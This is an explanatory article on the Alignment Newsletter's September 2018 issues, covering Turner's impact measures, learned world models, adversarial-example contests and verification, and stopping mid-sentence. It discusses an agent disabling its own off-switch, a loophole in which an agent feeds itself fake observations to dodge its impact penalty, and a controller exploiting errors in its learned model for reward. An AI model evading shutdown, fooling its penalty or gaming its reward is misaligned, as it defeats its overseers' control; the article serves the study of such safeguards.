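# The Alignment Newsletter in September 2018 (issues #22 to #25)

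## How the newsletter was made and who read it

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want them to do. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018 while a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Each issue listed recent papers, blog posts and podcasts. Shah summarized some of them and usually added an opinion. The four issues of September 2018, numbers 22 to 25, went to roughly 600 subscribers.

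Many of the papers in these issues concern reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. Each time the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Alignment researchers also use the older idea of a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for an agent. An ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected score. Much alignment research is about what happens when the reward or utility function that engineers write down differs from what they intended.

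### From a seminar to a mailing list

The newsletter began as a way to save CHAI researchers time. At a seminar someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to the group. Shah already collected and summarized papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job himself and include a short summary of each paper and advice on who should read it. He ran the digest inside CHAI for a little under two months before the first public issue on 9 April 2018, because he thought people would try only so many new things and did not want to offer them a rough product. He also privately committed to continuing for at least six months, a period that covers all four September issues.

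Shah kept a spreadsheet with a row for each work, listing its category, title, authors, summary, opinion and the issue that carried it. A script turned the new rows into an email. He later suggested that readers think of the spreadsheet as the real product and the weekly email as its changelog.

The AI Alignment Forum, a second outlet for alignment research, was taking shape in the same months. Only members may post on the website, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, an open discussion site about rationality and AI. Researchers were using the Forum before it officially opened. On 27 August 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the mathematical theory of alignment, listed several posts on the "new" Forum and referred its readers to Shah's newsletter for discussion of them. The Forum officially launched in the autumn, and Shah reported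 the launch in #31. By then he was preparing a series of posts on value learning for the launch.

### What an issue contained

Shah also posted every issue on LessWrong, where readers could vote and comment. GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, dates #21 to Monday 27 August, and #23 and #24 to two successive Mondays. If the newsletter kept to its weekly schedule, #22 went out on 3 September.

| Issue | Date (2018) | LessWrong score | Comments |
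|---|---|---|---|
| #22 | 3 September (inferred) | 18 | 0 |
| #23 | 10 September | 16 | 0 |
| #24 | 17 September | 10 | 6 |
| #25 | 24 September | 18 | 3 |

Each issue opened with highlights, the works Shah thought most worth reading. One highlight in #24 was a Google contest to build image classifiers that never make a confident mistake. Other works followed under headings such as "Learning human intent", "Preventing bad behavior" and "Verification", with a separate section for AI progress not directly linked to safety. For many works, the newsletter gave only the title, a link and the authors' names. The totals below for #23 and #25 count each work once, even if it appears both in the highlights and under its category.

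| | #23 | #25 |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Pong and Nair on robots that set their own practice goals; Turner on what an impact measure should do; Ha and colleagues on learned world models | Turner's new impact measure; Ngo on realism about rationality |
| Works listed | 16 | 26 |
| With a summary | 9 | 6 |
| With a summary and an opinion | 7 | 6 |
| Without a summary | 7 | 20 |

The list grew by ten works in two weeks while the number of summaries fell by three, but some of the summaries in #25 were much longer. The one on a method for proving neural networks robust runs to five paragraphs, followed by two paragraphs of opinion. Shah first aimed to tell researchers what to read. Over time he came to want some summaries detailed enough that researchers could skip the paper.

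The entry in #23 on *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, by Víctor Gallego and colleagues, is at the other extreme. Shah told readers that he had skimmed the paper for five minutes. As he understood it, the paper adds an adversary to the standard one-agent model of reinforcement learning. The agent must then predict an opponent who is predicting the agent, which creates a regress. The paper stops the regress with "level-k" thinking, in which a level-2 player models a level-1 opponent, who models a level-0 opponent, who models no one. Gallego and colleagues tested the idea on simple matrix games and on a small grid world in which the agent may face a friend or a foe.

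Shah was unsure what this added to ordinary two-player game theory, which already has methods for computing equilibria, and he warned that he had probably missed something. One fair answer is that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who reasons fully, while a level-k model lets the agent exploit one who stops after a step or two. A reader who saw only Shah's opinion might have skipped the paper for a weak reason, but his warning about the five minutes came first, so readers could tell that the opinion was not a considered verdict.

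The same issue carried a correction to #16, in which Shah had covered work by Smitha Milli, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues. They had shown that an outsider can rebuild a model by collecting enough of the gradients commonly used to explain its decisions. A gradient shows how strongly each part of the input pushes the output up or down. Shah had suggested adding noise to the gradients as a defence. Milli pointed out to him that she and her colleagues had already tested a similar case using SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the attack still recovered the whole model.

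Shah printed the point in #23 but said that he did not really understand SmoothGrad, so he did not know what to conclude. He was right to be cautious. SmoothGrad adds noise to make explanations look cleaner, whereas a company trying to hide its model could use a different kind of noise, or more of it, and accept worse explanations. Milli's result counts against using SmoothGrad's noise as a defence, but it does not settle whether noise chosen to hide the model would work.

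Shah did not write all of September's entries. Richard Ngo volunteered that month to contribute summaries, and Dan Hendrycks, who covered robustness and uncertainty, joined soon afterwards. None of the entries in #23 bears Ngo's name. In #25 Ngo wrote three of the six summaries: one on a post about decision theory by Abram Demski, one on a podcast with the philosopher William MacAskill, and one on an arcade game as a test for reinforcement learning. The opinions under them still began "My opinion", as Shah's did, so a reader had to check the note beside the title to see whose opinion it was. (By #31 the labels gave the writer's name.)

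Ngo's arrival helped fill a gap in the coverage. Shah admitted in 2019 that he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of ideal reasoning, because he found it hard to understand. In #23, an agent foundations post on counterfactuals and "reflective oracles" got only a link, with no summary. In #25, Ngo wrote a full summary of Demski's post, though he was sceptical of this kind of research. He explained his doubts in an essay on realism about rationality, which Shah included in the same issue's highlights, and referred back to that essay in his opinion of Demski's post.

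The newsletter did not give authors' institutions. Of the 15 works summarized in #23 and #25, three came from Google, two were podcasts from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and two were posts by Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. One was Demski's post, from MIRI, and one came from robot-learning researchers at Berkeley. The other papers came from MIT, Carnegie Mellon, the US Army Research Laboratory and a mathematics institute in Madrid, and the last two works were blog posts by Ngo and Alex Mennen. Shah thus looked well beyond the few groups that worked on alignment full time. None of the summarized papers came from DeepMind or OpenAI, but two issues are too few to show a preference, and #31 highlighted an OpenAI result on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

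From the start, Shah made it a rule to avoid strong criticism of particular pieces of research in the newsletter. He kept his sharper disagreements for the Alignment Forum, private messages, conversation and the version that circulated inside CHAI. He accepted that this could make the newsletter duller and hold back some argument, which he thought could happen elsewhere. When he wrote in these issues that he was "not sure" what a paper added, he may have thought worse of it than he wrote.

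### Readers, hours and influence

In April 2019, a year after the first public issue, Shah published a review of the project with readership figures. The list had 590 subscribers at #19, in August 2018, and 653 at #30, in late October. September fell in a stretch when no issue brought more than 25 new subscribers. The largest jump, of 139 subscribers, followed Shah's announcement of the newsletter in April 2018. The next largest, of 112, came between two issues in July, after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, praised the newsletter on Twitter.

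The list had 889 subscribers by 5 April 2019. Just over half of them typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15 percent clicked on a link. Shah did not know who most of them were. He guessed that technical and policy researchers in AI safety would account for 100 to 200 subscribers even if most of those researchers had signed up. He also looked up 25 subscribers at random. The largest group was six researchers with no public sign of interest in existential risk from AI, and he could not easily identify another five people. This puzzled him, because he wrote for specialists and left much of their jargon unexplained.

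Apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented to Shah on the content only about once every three or four weeks. His *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the index of issues on LessWrong, shows nine comments in total under the four September issues. GreaterWrong shows 159 comments under Turner's post on a new impact measure and 147 under Ngo's essay, both of which Shah highlighted. People argued about the research where it was posted and used the newsletter mainly as a guide to it. Shah therefore had few chances to learn that he had misread something, which makes the correction from Milli notable.

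Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. In April 2019 Ngo and Hendrycks together added another two to five hours a week. Shah would have done some of this reading anyway, so he also estimated the extra time the newsletter took, which had risen from four or five hours a week at the start to between eight and ten. Over the year he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, 300 to 400 of them extra. He compared the extra hours to the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers and talks. He thought the newsletter was probably worth it, mostly because people in the field kept thanking him, but he saw a real chance that better information would change his mind.

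The harm he worried about most was an information cascade. If nearly everyone in a small field reads the same digest, they may all pick up a belief from it, notice that their colleagues share it, and take the agreement as further evidence. He argued that each issue covered too much for any single idea to spread this way, so only large themes that he repeated often could. The clearest example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture was still common among researchers after a year of newsletters. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole paradigm just because others had.

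This is a good answer for large themes, on which most readers already had their own views, but a weaker one for small judgements. Someone deciding whether to open an unfamiliar paper on adversarial agents may have had only Shah's paragraph to go on. If that paragraph was wrong, probably fewer people read the paper and nobody noticed. A commenter on his review called the newsletter "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for alignment research and suspected that it was the main source for many subscribers. Shah agreed that it had a strong amplifying effect among safety researchers.

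The newsletter later expanded. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that contributors could now be paid, that eight people were writing summaries, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. In #122 Rohin Shah told readers that he had joined DeepMind, and that anyone who had been discounting his summaries of CHAI's work should now discount his summaries of DeepMind's. The list had passed 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. By then issues had become rare, and #172 opened with an apology for a long hiatus. The last issue in the LessWrong index is #173, which is also the latest episode of the audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The podcast dates it to 21 July 2022.

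## Limiting side effects: the impact measures in issues #23 and #25

A person who programs a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot loses no reward by knocking the vase over. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, and a more capable system could do far more damage if the designer left something out. One proposed remedy is an impact measure, a number that represents how much an action changes the world. The designer subtracts it from the agent's reward so that the agent does its job while disturbing little else. If this worked, even a system with a badly wrong goal would do only small harm.

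Two of the five highlights in #23 and #25 were posts by Turner on impact measures. He described what a good one would have to do in the first post and proposed one, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in the second.

### Sixteen requirements and one more

Turner drew up his list of sixteen requirements with very powerful agents in mind, which might find any loophole. Some of the requirements close loopholes in earlier proposals. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the measure compares the world with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing. The agent can rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it breaks as it would have anyway. Turner wanted a measure that gives no incentive for such "offsetting". He also wanted to exclude "clingy" agents, which stop people from changing things, and agents that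 get someone else to do the damage. A plan should stay low-impact if the operators switch the agent off halfway through, so a plan that involves juggling bombs would fail. Before they turn the agent on, the operators should also know the most impact it could have.

Four more requirements are that the measure work for any goal, in any environment, however the agent represents the world, and without information about human values. The last requirement caused most of the argument. Turner saw an impact measure as a backup in case engineers fail to give a system the right values. If the measure also relied on learned values, the same mistake could make it fail too. He added that building a reliable value-based measure must be as hard as solving alignment, because an agent built to minimize that measure would already be aligned and wouldn't need the backup.

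In #23 Shah called the requirements generally good, though he did not know how anyone could verify that a measure met them. He added the requirement that the measure alone should rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, yet still let AI do most of what people used it for in 2018. He doubted that this was possible without some knowledge of values, citing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. If people had prized human superiority at games very highly, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program would have been the same. A measure that ignores values has to rate AlphaGo the same in that world as in ours, so it either permits the catastrophe or forbids a harmless program.

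Turner first replied that AlphaGo arguably has a minuscule objective impact. Shah said this was his point, since an impact measure would then fail to prevent the catastrophe. Turner later gave a better answer, that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to win in future, for instance by switching the agent off. A loss would make only a goal such as "never lose once" permanently unachievable, and he thought human goals were not like that. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, suggested that the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering might be.

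Turner's answer works for most things people care about, but it depends on people being able to live with losses they can recover from. A measure built on this answer would still rely on that assumption about human values, even though it would not need a list of them.

### How AUP scores an action

Turner defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip leaves an agent able to do almost anything else afterwards, while turning the planet into paperclips rules out many other goals. Gaining abilities also counts as impact, because an agent that collects money, computing power or influence becomes better at nearly everything, including things its designers would not want.

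To turn this into a number, AUP starts with a set of goals, which in the post is every utility function that a computer could calculate, each scoring the agent's future from 0 to 1. Simpler goals count for more, because a goal u whose description is ℓ(u) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), and each extra bit halves the weight.

For each goal, the agent estimates an attainable value, Qᵤ, which is the best score it could expect over a fixed number of future steps if it pursued only that goal from then on. Turner compared a score to the dollars a person has, and an attainable value to the further dollars they could earn within a year. If its operators shut the agent down, its attainable value is zero for every goal.

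The agent then compares acting with doing nothing. Suppose it plans to open a door, cross a room and sit down. To find the impact of crossing the room, it imagines opening the door and then waiting until the plan would have ended. It also imagines opening the door, crossing the room and then waiting. It works out the attainable values at the end of each version and takes the absolute difference for each goal, so that gains and losses both count. With h for everything that has happened before the action aₖ, the penalty is

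Penalty(h, aₖ) = Σᵤ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · | E[Qᵤ(h_inaction)] − E[Qᵤ(h_action)] |

where E is the average over what the agent expects to observe, and the two histories are the two versions of the plan.

A raw penalty of 0.3 means little by itself, so Turner proposed a yardstick. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit, and the designers give the agent a budget of N such units. If u_A is the agent's original utility function, it instead maximizes

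u′_A(plan) = u_A(plan) − Σₖ Penalty(h, aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit)

with the sum running over every action in the plan. The original utility cannot exceed 1, and doing nothing costs nothing and never scores below 0. An action with a penalty of more than N units therefore always loses to doing nothing.

The full version has several safeguards. Past penalties count against the agent for a long period, such as a century, so it cannot start afresh after each plan. The agent also receives a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 for any action that it expects to enlarge the impact unit, since a larger unit would loosen its impact budget.

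An invented example with three goals shows the arithmetic:

| Goal | Weight | Attainable value after doing nothing | Attainable value after the action | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The penalty is 0.30. With an impact unit of 0.05 and N = 5, the budget is 0.25. The agent would have to subtract 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 from its utility, so it refuses. With N = 10, the budget is 0.50 and the deduction falls to 0.6. The action is within budget, but the agent will take it only if it gains more than 0.6 on its original goal. The designers have to choose N. Turner advised starting very low, raising it until the agent became useful, and then stopping.

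He also proved that any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal also changes its ability to achieve at least one other goal. This is only a weak guarantee that agents can't avoid the penalty. The set of goals includes every computable one, even "take exactly this action now", so any action changes the agent's ability to achieve some goal. Shah thought the theorem mainly showed that AUP favours doing nothing.

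### Seven small worlds and an off-switch

Turner tested AUP in seven gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In six of them the agent had to

- reach a goal without pushing a block irretrievably into a corner,
- avoid breaking a vase,
- avoid running over a dog,
- break through an obstacle only if a building was on fire,
- let a person eat their sushi in peace, or
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.

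In the seventh, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch, and the right behaviour was to leave the switch alone. The version of AUP that could plan ahead in the simulator behaved well, but a version that learned by trial and error had trouble with the dog and the off-switch. It could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

The natural rival was relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and colleagues. It asks how much harder an action makes it to get to each possible state of the world. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, gives its penalty as

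(1/|S|) Σₛ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Here S is the set of all states, sₜ is the present state and s′ₜ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state, shrinks as the route from x to y gets longer, and is 0 if there is no route. The "max" discards any state that has become easier to reach.

Turner predicted, without running the experiment, that relative reachability would pass the first six tests and fail the seventh. Shah found the six results unsurprising because the goals in Turner's tests were just "be in this state of the board", one for each state, so AUP was measuring almost the same thing as relative reachability. The tests therefore provided little evidence about the richer goals that set AUP apart. Turner acknowledged a similar complaint, that simple worlds like these could not show much about a powerful agent.

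Shah's summary in #25 described the handling of shutdown as an extra feature of AUP. In a comment under the issue, Krakovna pointed out that it came from a separate choice to count gains as well as losses. In the invented example, goal A became easier and goal C harder. If only losses count, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the agent may act even at N = 5.

One of Turner's examples shows what this means for an off-switch. An agent stands in a row of three squares and has three equally weighted goals, one for being in each square. It believes there is a 95 percent chance that a person is about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will probably be unable to achieve any of the goals. Disabling the switch would let it achieve any one of them, which raises all three attainable values by 0.95, so the penalty is 0.95. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the deduction is 1.9, and the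 agent leaves the switch alone. If only losses counted, the penalty would be zero and would not deter the agent from disabling the switch. By the same logic, relative reachability would protect the off-switch if it counted gains.

By default, Krakovna had penalized only losses in ability, because an agent that is also penalized for every gain may refuse to remove even an ordinary obstacle. In the seventh gridworld, the square that stops the agent could be a supervisor's switch or a piece of junk, and the agent has no information to tell them apart.

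Shah replied that he had found her longer comment on Turner's post helpful and would probably add a note to the next newsletter. In issue #26 he named Krakovna, set out the design choices and recommended her comment to readers. He also listed a loophole found by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford. The agent could build a device that feeds it exactly the observations it would have had if it had done nothing. AUP's goals score what the agent observes and does, so the penalty would be close to zero whatever happened in the outside world. Turner proposed forbidding any step that does not directly help with the agent's original goal, which would rule out building such a device. Shah gave no opinion on whether this would work.

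### Objective, safe and useful

Shah called AUP "quite a big improvement for impact measures", but he was not sure that an AUP agent could do anything useful. More generally, he thought it hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful work.

His example again concerned the off-switch. Shutdown reduces every attainable value to zero, so any action that changes the chance of shutdown affects all of them. In the invented example, the weighted average of the attainable values after doing nothing is 0.6. An action that made the operators ten percentage points more likely to switch the agent off would add about 0.06 to the penalty, which is more than one impact unit, before counting its other effects. Most useful actions in the real world affect what people think of a machine, and so can change the chance that they switch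 it off.

Turner agreed that this might happen and was unsure whether it was a flaw. An agent penalized heavily for alarming its operators has a reason to avoid whatever they would object to. Shah answered that this reintroduced human values. The more AUP relied on people's approval, the less it met Turner's own requirement of independence from values. Turner correctly said that the formula needed no information about values. But the protection then depends on the operators noticing a problem and being willing to act, and the measure was supposed to help when other safeguards had failed.

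Shah also noticed that Turner's sixteen requirements did not include usefulness. A "measure" that gives a penalty of 1.01 to every action except doing nothing would stop the agent from ever acting, yet it would meet every requirement except the one that the measure should capture a natural concept. Turner replied that the natural-concept requirement mattered, and said he was thinking of adding another requirement. Shah also objected to the rule against enlarging the impact unit. Almost any action will make the unit slightly larger or smaller, so he expected the rule to forbid about half of all actions. Turner called this "a great point".

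Shah and Turner never settled the general claim. Shah guessed, with little confidence, that AUP could not safely design a robot to care for the elderly, and he said that he had not proved the three aims incompatible. Turner answered that he had worked on AUP alone for two months and that people had been wrong before about what impact measures could not do. Shah then restated his view as a demand that anyone who proposes a measure explain why the argument does not apply to it. The demand is reasonable even though the objection is unproved, and AUP had not yet met it.

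Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, questioned the aim of limiting impact. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world faster and more complicated until people no longer understood where it was heading. People would then want AI's help with tasks such as negotiating agreements or improving institutions. He did not see how the bad outcomes involved more impact than this help did. Turner thought that limiting how much each system could change the world would at least slow things down.

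### What became of the idea

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but wrote that he expected little from impact measures. Turner responded by asking other researchers for their best reasons for pessimism. Krakovna's first reason was that if the goals in AUP's set are random, most will concern irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules, and these will outweigh whatever people care about. Her next was about butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may change which children are eventually born, so no action has a small impact if everything counts. Filan, then a doctoral student at CHAI, had a similar worry. He suspected that picking out the changes that matter would take as much human input as learning values directly.

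Krakovna suggested choosing goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. She accepted that this gives up strict objectivity, because she thought an impact measure only needed to be easier to build than a full account of human values.

Turner's experiments went better than these worries might suggest. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli wrote a simpler version in *Conservative Agency*, one of two papers he later discussed on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on catastrophic risk from AI. The set of all computable goals gave way to a limited list, and, as Barnett sets out, the penalty became a plain sum of absolute differences:

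Σᵣ | Qᵣ(s, a) − Qᵣ(s, ∅) |

where s is the present state, a the action, ∅ doing nothing, and r each goal on the list. The agent avoided side effects in gridworlds even when the goals were random. Turner later got good results in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, with just one random goal. He said he would once have thought anyone who predicted this was nuts.

His explanation was that most goals need the same things, such as resources and freedom to act, so a change in the agent's power affects its ability to achieve even an arbitrary goal. The results are evidence that an impact measure can leave an agent useful without relying on human values, at least in a small world. They are much weaker evidence about safety in Shah's sense, since none of these agents could look for a catastrophic plan that the measure would miss.

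Both researchers whose measures Shah had compared moved towards his view. In an August 2019 comment on Barnett's post, Turner wrote that his own sixteen requirements should no longer guide the field but that Shah's three were "about right". He also called it a mistake to have introduced AUP with all utility functions. He now thought the real idea was an agent that achieves its goal without gaining or losing power. Krakovna said in another episode of AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably could not be both useful and independent of values, and credited Shah with the point.

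By 2020 Turner was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Competing developers would be tempted to drop a safeguard that slowed their systems down, and the approach could fail if just one of them set the budget too high. He valued the research mainly for making people less confused about power. It led him to the second paper he discussed on AXRP, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which studies mathematically why agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. Shah was a co-author.

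Turner has since put a warning at the top of the AUP post on his website. The post treats a reward function as a statement of what the agent is trying to achieve, which he now considers a serious misconception. In his view, rewards shape an agent's habits during training, and the agent need not end up pursuing reward. If so, subtracting a penalty from the reward may teach an agent to be careful in the situations it trains on, but does not guarantee that the agent will weigh its impact in other situations.

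## Machine-learning papers: learned representations, adversarial examples and verification

The first highlight in #23 was a blog post by Vitchyr Pong and Ashvin Nair, robot-learning researchers at Berkeley, on their paper *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. The post explained how a robot that sees through a camera can set its own goals. Such a robot can't use every possible image as a goal, as Turner's gridworlds could with every arrangement of the board, because even a small image has more possible arrangements of pixels than any program could list.

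### Goals and worlds made from pictures

The method builds on hindsight experience replay, a trick for tasks in which the agent earns a reward only if it succeeds. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to the left edge of a table but leaves it in the middle. The arm gets no reward, so it learns nothing from the attempt. But the same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been to put the puck in the middle. The algorithm therefore replaces the recorded goal with the position the puck reached, adds the reward, and learns from the altered record.

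This is harder when the goal is a photograph, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives about the same error for a puck a few centimetres from its target as for one on the far side of the table. Pong, Nair and their co-authors therefore first trained a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the other rebuilds the picture from the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, so a code drawn at random from it usually produces a plausible scene. The robot practises by drawing a code and trying to recreate the scene it represents.

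The arm's reward is the negative distance between the code of its next picture and the code of the goal. In an invented example with two-number codes, the goal is (0.2, 0.7) and the next picture is (0.5, 0.3). The distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the reward is −0.5. If the goal had been (0.5, 0.4), the reward for the same movement would have been −0.1. The arm can therefore use one recorded movement to learn about many goals, including some it has never reached.

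Shah called this a "relatively simple yet powerful idea" and thought babies probably explore in a similar way. He credited some of the flexibility to using Q-learning, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to, instead of DDPG, the algorithm in the original hindsight work. That isn't quite right, since DDPG is itself a form of Q-learning adapted to continuous movements. The flexibility comes mostly from the reward, which a program can compute for any picture and any goal, and which is still informative when the arm misses.

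David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same kind of autoencoder to model a whole game in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, another highlight of #23. For a car-racing game, the encoder turned each frame into a code of 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, predicted the next code from the current code and the action. A simple controller steered the car using the code and the network's memory. The controller had only 867 adjustable weights, against more than four million in the autoencoder, so Ha and Schmidhuber could train it by a kind of artificial evolution. They tried many slightly different controllers, kept those that drove best and varied them again.

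The controller averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Without the recurrent network's memory, the average fell to 632. The second test was a level of the shooting game *Doom* in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The controller practised entirely in a version of the game predicted by the recurrent network, and its reward was the number of steps it survived. In the real game it then lasted 1,092 steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the level.

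Shah's summary doesn't mention that, in early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that sometimes kept the imaginary monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game almost deterministic, the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did. A controller trained there survived more than 2,000 steps in the imagined game but only about 190 in the real one, which was no better than random play. Adding randomness made the model's mistakes harder to exploit. This may be the paper's most interesting result for alignment researchers, because the controller in those early experiments earned reward by exploiting an error in the model it trained on.

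Shah instead took up an objection from Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, that an autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild the picture, which may not be what the task depends on. Whiteson thought the method did well because the difference hardly mattered in these two games. Ha and Schmidhuber had seen signs of the problem. Their autoencoder reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls in *Doom* but missed relevant tiles on the racing track. Pong and Nair's robots have the same problem, since a small object takes up few pixels and may barely affect the code.

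DeepMind's MuZero avoided the problem in 2019 with a model that predicts rewards and good moves without reconstructing the image. Training inside a learned model now also works for much longer tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a model of *Minecraft* from recorded play and practised only inside it. It could then sometimes mine a diamond in the real game, which takes thousands of actions.

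Unlike either of the highlighted papers, one by Nicholas Waytowich and colleagues, also in #23, proposed guiding the agent with several kinds of human input in sequence. The system first copies demonstrations. A person then steps in when it is about to make a mistake, and later only rates its behaviour. Ratings can take the system past human skill, because people can recognize good performance that they couldn't produce. The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning. Shah liked the general idea but wished they had built it. He asked how the later stages would update the reward if the system inferred one from the demonstrations.

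Ngo had a different complaint about an experiment in #25 with the arcade game *Space Fortress*, which Akshat Agarwal and colleagues had proposed as a test because players must sometimes change strategy abruptly. Standard algorithms failed at the game until the team redesigned the rewards to highlight those changes, after which their agent beat human players. Ngo thought the game was a good benchmark but found the result unsurprising, since researchers already knew that well-chosen rewards help.

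### Birds, bicycles and unrestricted attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the usual test, the attacker starts with a photograph that the model classifies correctly and may change each pixel by at most a small amount, written ε. People can barely see the change, so the correct label stays the same and nobody has to check it. Real attackers can make larger changes, and models can also face unfamiliar pictures without any attacker. In #23, Shah picked out a Google competition in which models trained mostly on photographs from North America and Europe had to classify photographs from other parts of the world. He hoped that some entries would contain general solutions.

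*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced another Google contest on 13 September, this time without the limit on changes. Shah made it a highlight of #24. A model had to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker could submit any picture of either, including a new photograph, a 3D rendering or a collage. The organizers would throw out only pictures that people found ambiguous or unclear, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

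*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the proposed rules. A model could decline to answer on any attacker's picture, but to prevent it from declining every time, the rules required it to answer on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary photographs and get all of those answers right. An attack succeeded if every human judge gave one answer and the model confidently gave the other. Defenders had to publish their code and trained models so that attackers could design pictures against a particular defence. Each new defence also had to withstand every attack submitted so far. Half of the prize money would go to the first selected defence that survived for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

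A single mistake was enough to break a defence, so a model that got one picture in a million wrong would lose if an attacker found that picture, even though it would score almost perfectly on an ordinary test.

Shah liked the format because it seemed to be "actually answering the question we care about" for a simple task. To build a defence, he would first collect a lot of varied training data, then shrink the model to make it more likely to generalize, and only then try defences from the research literature.

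Later work made the second step look less promising. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, and labelled them with that wrong class. A new model trained only on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so it must have learned patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell the classes apart. A smaller model might well keep those patterns, since they are useful on ordinary images. Shah accepted the paper's explanation of adversarial examples when he covered it.

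Other research supported the decision to lift the limit. Yang Song and colleagues trained a network to generate realistic pictures, searched among them for ones that a classifier got wrong, and had people confirm the correct labels. Their pictures got past every defence they tried, including some with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees still held because they covered only small changes to known images. In Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), Hendrycks described much of the research on small changes as work on a simplified problem and thought the new contest was a suitable step towards realism.

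The organizers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: 1,000 pictures with small pixel changes, 1,000 shifted or rotated ones, and 100 from a "boundary" attack, which looks for small changes using only the model's answers. The code page for the contest, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results as the percentage correct when the model may decline to classify a fifth of the pictures.

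| Defence | Date | Ordinary photographs | Shifted or rotated | Small changes | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's baseline, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The page still lists the December 2019 entry as under review and the full contest as in preparation. The contest seems never to have opened, so nobody could win the 90-day prize. A perfect score on 2,100 fixed pictures is little evidence that a model can withstand unrestricted attacks, and Brown and colleagues had expected entries tailored to the warm-up that would fail elsewhere.

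Nicholas Carlini, one of the organizers, later gave a bleak account of the field in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers had written about 9,000 papers in ten years, mostly on the restricted problem of small changes. The best results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, improved steadily until 2020 and then levelled off over the next four years. He also showed how he had broken a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character in the attack code, which cut the defended model's accuracy from 92 percent to 5 percent. Shah was right that the contest posed a better question than the usual tests, but researchers were still struggling with the easier problem of small changes.

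### Proving that no attack exists

A model that survived 90 days of attacks might still make mistakes that nobody had found. Verification aims to prove that a model makes no mistakes within a stated set of inputs. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, by Kai Xiao and colleagues at MIT, describes a way to train networks so that such proofs are faster. Shah covered the paper in #25.

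A neural network consists largely of weighted sums, which a solver handles easily. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

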